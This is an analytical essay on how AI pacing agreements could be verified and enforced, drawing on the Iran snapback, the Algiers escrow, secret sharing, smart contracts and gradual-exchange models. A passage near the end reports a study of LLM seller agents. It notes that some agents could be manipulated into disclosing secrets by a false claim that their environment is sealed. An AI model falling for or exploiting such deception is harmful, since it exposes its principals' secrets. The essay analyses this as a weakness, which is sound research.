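A pacing agreement needs a finer measure than total compute, because a company that slows its research may still want to use all its chips to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes such a measure. In its illustration, a developer under no limit uses 66 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable. Under a pacing agreement, that share falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

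The company would first log every job its chips perform. Each entry would record the chip-hours, chip type, time, and person or account responsible, and entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define the boundary precisely and that many cases will be disputable.

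Every two weeks, the company would publish the resulting shares, along with its method, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it did not class as capabilities work, chosen at random but with a higher chance of selection for projects that used more compute. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

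Dean and Larsen judge the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. Suppose this means six percentage points of a company's compute, and the agreement caps capabilities work at 20 per cent. If any reading above 20 is penalised, a company that uses exactly its allowance will often be penalised by mistake. It could protect itself by staying at 14 per cent, but it would then give up capabilities work that the agreement allows. If only readings above 26 are penalised, no honest company is penalised. But if errors are equally likely in both directions, a company that really uses 26 per cent escapes about half the time, and detection is certain only above 32. A penalty that grows with the size of the excess would reduce the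 problem, because small violations and small measurement errors would both bring small penalties.

Dean and Larsen's proposal also includes a role for courts. They want companies to publish the figures where a false statement carries a penalty, first in the safety framework that California already requires and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation. A judge would then need to find only that a company had misreported what its chips were doing, without having to rule that it had promised rivals to go slower.

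### Four ways to reach a verdict

After inspectors report, someone has to decide whether their findings justify a penalty. The parties can make the penalty automatic, put it to a vote, appoint a neutral panel to decide, or let each party judge for itself.

An automatic trigger suits events that nobody can seriously dispute, such as whether a party let inspectors in by the deadline. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate with nuclear inspections counts as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can also define the refusal itself as a breach. Nobody then has to prove what the party was hiding. But an automatic rule makes no allowance for a power failure or a misread sensor. It also encourages parties to focus on the measured event, so a company may send every report on time but falsify the contents.

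A vote lets the members consider the circumstances, but they will also consider their own interests. If they act on only half of the findings, whoever is accused, the effective p and q in the earlier example fall to 0.4 and 0.025, and the workable range moves from 53–400 to about 107–800. The deal still works if the company can afford a larger pledge. But if the members always protect their friends, p is zero for a company with enough friends, and it is always zero for a member with a veto, so no pledge will deter either of them.

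A neutral panel can do better than either because it can treat strong and weak cases differently. If appeals to the panel overturned half of the wrongful findings and only a tenth of the correct ones, p would be 0.72 and q would be 0.025. The minimum pledge would rise slightly, to about 58, while the maximum would double to 800. The diamond merchants' rabbi played this role. States find it hard to agree on such a judge, and a panel's finding has no effect unless somebody acts on it.

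Unilateral judgment, in which one party decides alone that another has broken its promise, is the fastest method, and the accused cannot block it. It is also the most open to abuse, because the accuser may profit from the penalty. For example, a laboratory holding a cash bond could invent a breach to keep the money. An honest accuser can also start a dispute that neither side wants. If one country wrongly believes the other has cheated and suspends its own duties, the other sees an unprovoked breach and suspends its duties too.

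### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined several of these methods. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return the United Nations, the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions related to its nuclear programme. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China were also parties. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt in the UN Security Council to restore the sanctions.

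Security Council Resolution 2231 solved this by having the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, instead of whether to restore them. A party with a complaint first had to go through at least 35 days of talks, which could include a non-binding opinion from a three-member advisory board. If it still believed that Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments, it could notify the Council. The terms of six earlier sanctions resolutions would then apply again unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, including the one that had complained. Under this "snapback" mechanism, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not stop them.

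The Iran nuclear deal's mechanism for restoring sanctions could be used only against Iran. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the nuclear limits. Iran had no comparable penalty to impose and could only stop keeping its own promises. In 2019 it began to exceed the limits step by step.

In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, on the ground that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the claim. A month later the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, and most other governments ignored the announcement. The process was automatic once started, but other states still had to accept that the state starting it had the right to do so.

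Britain, France and Germany had better standing, but they hesitated for years. They opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Council, even after Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. They finally had to decide because the power to trigger the snapback would expire on 18 October 2025. By the time they notified the Council on 28 August, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

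No agreement followed. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China called their return legally void and declined to recognise it. Iran declared that an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA earlier that month no longer held.

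The snapback worked as its designers wanted as a voting rule, but it had failed as a deterrent long before, and the hostage condition suggests why. When the United States withdrew, Iran lost much of what it had been gaining from compliance, so R fell and a breach became relatively more attractive. K also fell, because American sanctions had already driven most Western companies out of Iran and the return of UN sanctions threatened less additional harm than in 2015. A penalty clause in an AI agreement could lose its force in the same way if one party withdrew the benefits early. The Iranian case also shows that a penalty can damage verification, since the accused may respond by sending the inspectors home.

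### The temptation to forgive

The Europeans' long wait was understandable, because by the time someone has proved a breach, the damage is done, and a penalty usually hurts both sides. In the running example, a laboratory that has lost its research to the company gets 40 in each later round if it refuses to deal again, but 60 if it accepts an apology and the company behaves. The company can foresee this, and if it expects to be forgiven, the threat of lost business no longer restrains it.

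Forgiveness can also undermine a hostage, especially one that the holder cannot use. Suppose the laboratory holds a hostage worth 41 to the company and nothing to itself. After a breach, the company offers to buy it back for 20. The laboratory gains by accepting, and the company ends with 80 instead of the 60 it would have earned honestly. A hostage of this type removes the laboratory's motive to invent a breach, but it also makes the laboratory easy to buy off after a real one. A cash bond makes the laboratory harder to buy off but gives it a motive to invent a breach. One solution is to give the hostage to a third party with instructions that the victim alone cannot change. Resolution 2231 worked similarly once its clock had started, because the sanctions returned unless the Council voted for leniency. But the complainants could delay starting the clock, and they did so for more than five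 years.

Some forgiveness is still desirable, because false alarms happen. A rule that ends cooperation for ever after the first adverse finding will sooner or later end it between two honest parties. The parties can instead agree on a suspension of L rounds. Let D be what the relationship is worth to an honest company over and above no deal, and let w again be its weight on the future. Each round of cooperation brings R − P, and after each there is a chance q that a false alarm causes a suspension. This gives

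D = (R − P) / [(1 − w) + wq(1 − wᴸ)].

The suspension deters a breach if the extra risk of it outweighs the immediate gain:

w(p − q)(1 − wᴸ)D ≥ T − R.

With w at 0.9, p at 0.8 and q at 0.05, a three-round suspension is too short and a four-round suspension is just long enough. With four rounds, the relationship is worth about 173 to an honest company, compared with 138 if the first finding ends it permanently and 200 if there were no false alarms. The parties should therefore fix the length of the suspension in advance and refuse to shorten it. Refusing will be the harder part, because the victim will be offered reasons to relent in every round.

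### Exclusion and the cost of punishing

A suspension is a form of exclusion, in which the other parties stop sharing a benefit with the violator. Exclusion suits parties that have no court or common police, because nobody has to seize anything. It works best if the violator can't easily replace what it has lost and the others lose little by withholding it. Scarce chips fit that description well, because the owner can use the freed capacity. Safety research is a poor fit, because withholding a finding from one more company saves the others almost nothing and may make everyone less safe if that company is reckless.

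A recent American rule suggests how much exclusion from compute could hurt, although the United States did not adopt it to punish a broken agreement. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign datacentre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented foreign capacity supplies about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The rule treats a datacentre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation, and nuclear inspectors treat silence the same way.

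ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. If the restriction does hold, the United States could not threaten to cut off China's access as a penalty under a future agreement, because China would already lack that access. The United States could offer renewed access as a reward for joining a pacing agreement, and only then would it have that access to withdraw.

Exclusion by a group also requires every member to bear part of the cost. Suppose four states can restore respect for an agreement by cutting off trade with a violator. This costs each state 20 in lost trade and brings each a benefit of 30, so all four gain if they act together. But if each state contributes a quarter of the effect, its own participation brings it only 7.5, and it would do better to keep trading while the other three punish the violator. Since all four have the same incentive, none of them punishes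 the violator. The remaining trade also becomes more profitable as others withdraw. For example, China has bought most of Iran's exported oil in recent years, at a discount, while American sanctions kept other buyers away.

Members can discourage trade with an excluded party by treating that trade as a breach. The United States does this unilaterally when it threatens to bar foreign banks and companies from its financial system for dealing with Iran. Many European firms have complied, but China's smaller refineries have not. Members could also share a forfeited bond among those who impose the penalty, which would cover their costs but give them a reason to declare violations that never happened. Or they could choose a penalty that needs no collective effort, such as chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

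### Enforcement in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the institute, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the scale of leading models in 2025, and require supervision of runs above 10²² operations. States would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. The United States and China, the treaty's two central members, would form an Executive Council, and an international technical body would carry out inspections.

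The draft gives a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council approves a short-notice inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council then finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

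All of these steps require consensus on the Council. On a plain reading, this lets the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites and findings against themselves, so the procedure offers no penalty against either. It could work well against any other country, provided that the two powers agree.

The draft applies the same power of refusal much more effectively to training. A supervised run cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so a disagreement keeps the chips idle. Facilities must also switch off chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. Deadlock under these provisions leads to restriction, as in the Iranian snapback, whereas deadlock under the provisions on violations favours the accused. The technical body can also order a pause if a run shows worrying results, but either Council member can veto that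 order, as it can any of the body's decisions.

If one of the two powers commits a violation, the only remaining response is unilateral action. Any member with credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. These range from cyber-sabotage to seizing chips and military strikes. The deterrent value of cyber-sabotage depends on how vulnerable each side's datacentres are. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions and asset restrictions. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer attack on its centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025. They say they made the threat explicit because clear incentives deter better.

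False alarms are the problem, because nobody can undo a strike on a datacentre that turns out to have been serving customers, whereas a panel can return a bond it took in error. Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the state that attacked can presumably block a finding against itself here too. A promise not to retaliate is also among those a state is least likely to keep after an attack it considers unjustified. If the violator is as powerful as the state that would attack it, fear of war may restrain both, and the violator can count on the other state's restraint.

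The draft also relies on exclusion. Sales of AI chips would normally be allowed between members and refused to outsiders, and members could later deny outsiders rented chips and access to AI models. Sales of chip-making equipment would face a stricter rule, even between members, because a state could otherwise join, build up its own supply of chips and then leave.

A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and after leaving it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond anything they found in earlier treaties. A state would also face the heaviest demands when it has already decided to stop cooperating. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, and the sanctions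 that followed did not make it stop.

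## What can be placed in escrow, and who can be trusted to hold it?

MIRI's draft treaty would collect a state's chips as the state withdrew from the treaty. In escrow, a party instead hands over an asset while it still wants the deal, and a third party holds the asset until stated conditions are met.

Suppose the company that promised a laboratory 5,000 chips deposits $41 million with a bank. The agreement has to specify a condition, for example that the laboratory can use the chips until 30 June. It also has to specify what evidence the bank will accept, since bankers can't inspect a datacentre. That evidence might be a certificate from an independent engineer. If the engineer certifies that the chips were available, the bank returns the money, and if the engineer certifies that they weren't, the bank pays it to the laboratory.

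The agreement also needs a rule for what happens to the money if the deadline passes with no certificate either way. Returning it to the company gives the company a reason to keep the engineer out, while paying it to the laboratory gives the laboratory a reason to dispute the engineer's access or findings. Leaving it in the bank hurts whichever side needs it sooner.

### The Algiers Accords

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets. By January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans. If the United States had returned the assets first, Iran could have kept the captives and asked for more. If Iran had freed the captives first, the United States could have kept the assets.

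Algeria mediated, and the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and its attached agreements divided the work of the escrow among three institutions. The Bank of England held the assets. Algeria's central bank, as escrow agent, told the Bank of England what to do with them. The Algerian government decided whether Iran had met the condition.

The deposit was $7.955 billion in cash, securities and about 1.63 million ounces of gold that the two sides agreed to value at $939.7 million. All of it belonged to Iran, so the United States was giving up control of the assets, not paying a ransom from its own funds. Once Algeria's central bank announced that the full sum had arrived, Iran had to let the captives leave immediately. The Algerian government would then certify in writing that all 52 people on an American list had safely left Iran, and its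 central bank would order the release of the deposit.

Iran received about $2.87 billion, a little over a third of the deposit. Of the rest, $3.667 billion went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other debts to American banks. The captives flew out on 20 January. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), an arbitration court that the Accords created, later recorded that the Bank of England made the loan repayment after Algeria's central bank confirmed that the captives had left.

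Under the deadlock rule, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified that the captives had left Iran. The notice period protected Iran against a US cancellation while the captives were already in the air, since Iran would still get its money if Algeria certified their departure within the three days. If the three days ran out first, or if Iran cancelled, the assets went back to the United States. Changing the escrow agreement required the written consent of all four signatories: the American government, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the central banks of Iran and Algeria.

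This escrow secured the departure of 52 captives from Iran, a single event that anyone could observe and Algeria could certify. After that, neither side had to trust the other about the captives. The Accords also contained an American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, which the escrow did not secure. That pledge had no end date, so Algeria could never have certified that it had been fulfilled. A promise not to train a model is hard to put in escrow for the same reason, unless it has an end date.

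### The account that Iran stopped refilling

The Accords moved Americans' claims against Iran out of American courts and into the new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. Iran agreed to keep money in a security account to pay the winners. In August 1981 the United States sent $2.038 billion of Iranian deposits to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into the account and passed the rest to Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to refill it to that level, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award. Anything left would then go back to Iran.

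Iran refilled the account for years, but stopped after some large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million on 5 November 1992. The United States complained in September 1993, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled in 2000 in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT*. Iran argued that every award had been paid in full and that the two remaining private claims were worth at most $62 million before interest. The tribunal replied that the text required $500 million, and that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as claims were settled, but had not. It found Iran in breach but declined to order a payment because it expected Iran to comply.

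Iran did not comply. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges asked Iran to refill the account and acknowledged that they had no power to enforce their decisions. They also refused an American request to suspend Iran's own claims until it paid.

The money already in the account worked as security because the Dutch bank could pay winners without Iran's cooperation. Iran's promise to refill the account had no collateral behind it. The United States had proposed paying any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance reached $500 million. The tribunal rejected this too, but negotiators could write such a term into a new agreement. They could also collect the whole deposit at the start and return part of it each year. That would avoid refills after small withdrawals, and it would not hold $500 million to secure $62 million of claims.

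### What an AI developer could deposit

Money suits escrow because a company that has deposited $41 million can't also spend it. The deposit can therefore back almost any promise, including a promise to go slower, provided that someone can detect a breach. It can also serve as a bond for the last step of a longer exchange.

Because model weights are a file, a developer can deposit a copy and keep its own. It can go on running the model, selling access to it and training it further. In the Trust Game, the deposit does not change the gain from cheating. If the United States and China each sent a copy of their best model to a vault in Geneva, neither country's AI research would slow down. A promise to delete all other copies would add little, because nobody can prove that a file no longer exists anywhere, and a developer with the training code, data and chips could train a replacement.

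Weight escrow can instead secure access to a model or continuity of service. Suppose a group of hospitals builds its diagnostic software on a model that the developer promises to supply for five years. The developer deposits the weights and the software needed to run them, and the holder gives both to the hospitals if the developer goes bankrupt or cuts them off for more than 30 days. The developer can keep its own copy, because the hospitals only need one that works. The holder should test the deposited model against the live service, since otherwise nobody would notice a damaged or outdated file until the hospitals needed it. The hospitals also need chips to run the model, and each deposit creates another place where the weights could be stolen.

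The holder could instead threaten to give the weights to rivals if the developer broke a promise. The weights would then be a hostage, but if the model were dangerous, carrying out the threat might do more harm than the breach.

Source code, the human-readable text of a program, has the same copying problem. Business customers already use escrow for it so that they can maintain a program if its maker fails. An AI developer's training code changes constantly, so a deposit would soon be out of date, but it can still serve as evidence. The developer can keep the code secret by depositing only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file. If the developer later shows inspectors an altered version, its hash won't match the deposited one, though a match wouldn't prove that the developer ran that code.

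Placing evaluation results in escrow is usually meant to ensure that they are disclosed. An evaluator could deposit its report before the developer sees it, with instructions to publish it on the day the model is released. The developer could then no longer press the evaluator to soften it. Two rival developers could each deposit their test results and have the holder exchange them simultaneously, so that neither has to disclose first. The holder would still need someone else to judge whether the tests were any good.

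A cryptographic key is a short secret that unlocks an encrypted file or signs an instruction for a machine to carry out. If a developer encrypts its weights but keeps an unencrypted copy, depositing the key secures no more than depositing the weights. A key can secure a promise not to do something only if the developer can't do it without the key. For example, chips can be designed to run only with a signed licence, which is a form of custody. The developer must also never have had a copy of the key, so the holders should create it themselves or use a device that creates it without ever revealing it.

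### Splitting a key among five holders

A single holder can lose a key, sell it or refuse to use it. Secret sharing, which cryptographers invented in 1979, divides a key among n holders so that any k of them can recover it and fewer than k learn nothing. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a computer picks a parabola whose height at zero is the key and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the key. Two points fit a different parabola for every possible key, so two holders are no better informed than none. (Real systems use arithmetic on remainders, which makes this exact.)

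If a key is split among five holders so that any three can release it, any three can also block its release, because the other two are not enough. In general, if release takes k of n holders, blocking takes n − k + 1. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a wrongful release, independently of the others. A lone holder would release the key wrongly 10 per cent of the time, but three or more of the five would agree to do so only 0.9 per cent of the time. If each holder also has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when a release is due, the chance that too few are available is also 0.9 per cent. Requiring four of the five holders cuts wrongful releases to about 0.05 per cent, but raises the chance that a proper release fails to about 8 per cent, because two missing holders are enough to stop it. Negotiators should prefer a high threshold if a wrongful release would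 be worse than a failed one.

These figures assume that the holders act independently, which is rare in politics. If the United States and China each chose two holders and agreed on a neutral fifth, the neutral holder in a 3-of-5 scheme could side with either pair and release the key over the other's objection, so both governments would have reason to pressure that person. In a 4-of-5 scheme, either pair could block a release, so every release would need the approval of at least one holder from each pair.

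Disclosure can't be undone, even when a key is split among several holders. Once three holders have combined their shares, anyone who has seen the key can keep a copy. Some systems avoid this by letting the holders jointly sign or decrypt without assembling the key, but a decrypted file can still leak.

### Can software hold the deposit?

A smart contract is a program that carries out transactions when conditions in its code are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Holden and Malani (2019) argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* that such programs can impose agreed damages without a court.

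Once one side of an agreement has committed itself, the other can demand better terms. In a 1902 American case, a cannery hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents a salmon. After it shipped them to Alaska, they refused to fish for less than $100. The cannery agreed but later refused to pay the increase. One court sided with the fishermen and an appeal court with the cannery, partly because it was hard to tell whether the men had exploited their position or had found the work harder than expected. A company halfway through a training run on rented chips could face a similar demand from its supplier.

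Even if a court would enforce a large agreed payment for breach, the parties may renegotiate it afterwards. A smart contract can take control of the money before any breach occurs. In one of Holden and Malani's examples, a tenant has $600 in her account two days before her $600 rent is due. If she pays by standing order, her bank would still let her spend $25 on dinner, and the rent payment would then fail. A smart contract could lock the $600 in advance.

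Software could also destroy forfeited money, which would leave a laboratory with no hostage to sell back cheaply and no reason to invent a breach to keep a cash bond. But nobody could return the money after a false alarm.

A smart contract can only move assets on its own network. If the tenant keeps her money in an ordinary bank, the program can record that she owes rent but can't collect it. Holden and Malani also overstate how hard it is to reverse a transaction. On networks such as Bitcoin, rewriting old entries takes more than half of the network's computing power, but the participants can agree to do it. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in a smart contract on the Ethereum network to take about 3.6 million units of its currency, and most participants adopted new software that moved the money back. Holden and Malani disclosed that they had both consulted for a blockchain start-up.

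### Secrets that only a chip can read

Buyers won't pay for an idea until the seller describes it, but once they have heard it they no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading its contents.

Suppose a laboratory wants to sell a safety technique to a developer. Each side instructs an AI agent, and the developer also gives its agent a spending limit. The two agents meet inside the sealed environment, where the laboratory's agent explains the technique in full. The developer's agent then offers a price or walks away. If both agents accept, the program releases the technique to the developer and the payment to the laboratory. If either walks away, or time runs out, the program deletes everything. Deletion serves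 the same purpose as returning the assets to the United States did in the Algiers escrow.

In the paper's model, the agents split the gains from trade equally. If the technique is worth $60 million with the developer's investment and $24 million without it, the developer pays $42 million and each side gains $18 million. Without the sealed environment, the laboratory would not disclose the technique and would have only the $24 million. The model tolerates mistakes by the agents because the spending limit caps any overpayment and the laboratory's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

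Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal selected facts about the technique instead. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift, for example, could pay for something proven to lift 10,000 pounds and receive an elephant. The proven fact can also be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, merely confirming that a nuclear chain reaction worked would have helped rival programmes. Proof that a new training method had succeeded would help rivals in the same way.

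The safety of the sealed environment depends on the honesty of the people who could break into it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the value of a secret it can protect, based on the chance of catching a break-in, the penalty for one and the number of hardware providers who would have to collude. To raise the ceiling, they would split the secret among several providers with a k-of-n scheme. A seller whose secret is worth more than the ceiling would reveal only part of it. The penalty would probably be far too small to protect the most valuable secrets in AI, such as the weights of a leading model. The arrangement also secures only the sale, not a promise about later use, because the developer can use the technique however it likes once a deal releases it.

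The agents may also behave differently from those in the model. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to act as the seller's agent for ten inventions and had another model score how much each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the agent was told it was not in a sealed environment and 0.45 when told it was. Adding an attestation, a certificate from the hardware that the environment is genuine, raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed attestation cut it to 0.09. The effect of a valid attestation varied widely between models. Compared with being told only that the environment was sealed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much, and GPT-4o disclosed about 71 per cent less.

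The study used no real secure hardware, and a low score might reflect bargaining tactics as well as distrust. Still, the results point to two ways the scheme could fail. A buyer might get secrets out of some agents just by claiming the room is sealed, and other agents might withhold them even when the room is sealed.

### The data source, the hardware maker and the host state

A smart contract can verify a payment on its own network, but not whether 5,000 chips are running in a datacentre. A person or sensor has to supply that information, and so controls whether the escrow is released, as the Algerian government did in 1981 when it certified that the American hostages had left Iran. If the report wrongly shows a violation, the contract will penalise an honest company faster than any court could. The parties could require three of five independent sources to agree, but this helps only if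 the sources don't all rely on the same faulty log.

Secure hardware shifts much of this trust to the chip's maker. An attestation is convincing because it is signed with a secret key that the maker put in the chip. A maker that misused its keys, or whose government forced it to, could vouch for an environment that was not sealed. American and Chinese negotiators would each have reason to worry about this with a chip from the other's country. If a secret were split between chips from both countries, neither government could read it alone, but either could block its release.

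The state where the deposit is held can interfere with any of these arrangements. Holden and Malani call government the biggest obstacle to smart contracts, but doubt that courts will interfere when experienced parties have freely chosen the terms. That offers less reassurance to rival AI developers, because antitrust authorities may object to the agreement itself. A court can also let the program run and then order whoever received the money to pay it back.

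States can also seize the deposit. The Iranian assets in the Algiers escrow were available only because the United States had frozen them. Since 2022 the European Union has frozen about €200 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. A Chinese company asked to deposit dollars or euros under a pacing agreement would have both examples in mind. Algeria had to stay neutral only briefly and confirm one visible fact, whereas the holder of a pacing deposit might have to resist pressure from Washington and Beijing for years.

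## Can the bargain be cut into steps so that stopping never pays?

If the parties exchange a little at a time, a third party holding assets for them has much less to guard. A party that cheats can take only what the other side delivers in one step. Cheating is harder to deter at the last step, because the cheat has no later steps to lose.

### Twelve tranches and one bond

Suppose a developer agrees to supply a rival with compute in return for the results of the rival's safety research. In invented units, the compute costs the developer 120 and is worth 180 to the rival. The rival loses 120 in advantage by sharing its results, which are worth 180 to the developer. Each side would gain 60 from the trade. But if the developer supplies all the compute first, the rival can avoid its loss of 120 by keeping its results, so the developer needs a bond of 120 from the rival.

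Now suppose they split the exchange into twelve equal monthly tranches. Each month the developer supplies compute that costs it 10, and the rival then hands over results that cost it 10. Each side gains 5 a month, and the developer never has more than 10 at risk. But in month 12 the rival already has its last compute and saves 10 by handing over nothing. The developer expects this, so it withholds that month's compute. The rival then has no reason to hand over results in month 11, and the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier month back to the first. Repeated deals with a known end date tend to fail this way. Smaller tranches would not help, because even a series of 1,200 has a last one.

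A bond of 10 from the rival does prevent it. An escrow agent holds the money throughout and pays it to the developer the first time the rival fails to deliver.

| Month | Saved by withholding results | Later gains lost | Bond lost | Net result for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55 | 10 | −55 |
| 6 | 10 | 30 | 10 | −30 |
| 11 | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With a bond of exactly 10, the rival would break even by cheating in month 12, so a bond slightly above 10 is enough to deter it. The same bond deters cheating in earlier months, when the rival would lose both the bond and every later gain. But the rival must forfeit the bond for cheating in any month. If it could forfeit the bond only in month 12, it would cheat in month 11, saving 10 and losing a later gain of 5. The developer needs no bond of its own, because it gets each batch of results only after supplying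 the compute.

Equal tranches also take more steps than necessary. The rival has more to lose at the start, so the developer can trust it with larger tranches early on. If each side's gain stays at half its cost, the same bond of 10 supports tranches of 38.75, 33.75, 22.5, 15 and 10, which add up to 120 in five steps. But the developer risks almost four times as much in the first step as it would with equal tranches.

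If nobody knows when the exchange will end, it may need no bond. Suppose the exchange has a probability c of continuing after each month. By cheating, the rival saves 10 now but loses 5c/(1 − c) in expected later gains, so it delivers if c is at least two-thirds. An exchange that lasts twelve months on average has a c of 11/12, which puts 55 at stake every month. If c is one-half, only 5 is at stake, and a bond of 5 has to make up the difference. The parties can use a smaller bond this way, but they can't be certain what they will receive. Even with an average of twelve months, the exchange has a 41 per cent chance of ending within six. The arrangement also requires that neither party know more than the other about when the exchange will end. A rival that is secretly negotiating a merger, for example, may know which month will be the last.

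### What economists have proved about gradual exchange

*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) studies a seller whose investment benefits a buyer whether or not the buyer pays, when no contract can make the buyer pay. If the seller has to invest all at once, it invests nothing. Pitchford and Snyder instead let the seller invest in instalments, each of which the buyer sees and then reimburses. After every instalment there is a fixed probability that the relationship breaks down. They prove that investment is then possible in a wide range of cases, and that the total gain approaches the maximum as the probability of breakdown approaches zero.

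No instalment in the model can exceed what the buyer expects to gain from continuing. As the investment nears its ceiling, less remains to be gained, so the instalments have to shrink. In the numerical example, the ideal investment is 1 and the chance of breakdown is 10 per cent. The first three instalments are 0.20, about 0.11 and about 0.08. The total never passes 0.81, but the parties can still expect 90 per cent of the possible gain, because the early instalments are the most valuable.

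The result holds only if the buyer can observe and repay each instalment at no cost. If each step has a fixed cost, the remaining gain eventually falls below the cost of continuing. Both sides can work out when that will happen, so the exchange again has a known end and unravels. An AI agreement would have such costs, because sending inspectors to a datacentre costs about the same whether they check a large tranche or a small one.

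*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two parties that can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Each gains when the other cooperates but loses by cooperating itself. One example is disarmament, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. Irreversibility helps because neither side can take back what it has done, but it also weakens punishment, because the victim of a cheat can only refuse to make more concessions. If both sides were supposed to disarm completely on the first day, neither would have anything left to withhold, so each would be better off keeping its weapons.

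Lockwood and Thomas prove that cooperation therefore has to rise step by step and never reaches its limit. If costs and benefits change smoothly, that limit is below full cooperation, however patient the parties are. This is because, near full cooperation, another joint step brings almost no net gain, but each side can still save the full cost of its own part by not taking it. In one example, each party's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and full cooperation is 1. If the parties value the next period at 80 per cent of the present one, the best they can do is start at 0.4 and rise gradually towards 0.8.

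The results are sharper when each unit of weapons given up has the same effect. Suppose it lowers the state's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its adversary's by 1. With the same 80 per cent weight on the future, the two can disarm by 37.5 per cent in the first step, reach 61 per cent after the second and 76 per cent after the third, and continue towards 100. If the weight is 50 per cent or less, they never start disarming. In both examples the loss from gradualism shrinks as the steps come closer together, but closer steps make it harder to keep down the number of inspections.

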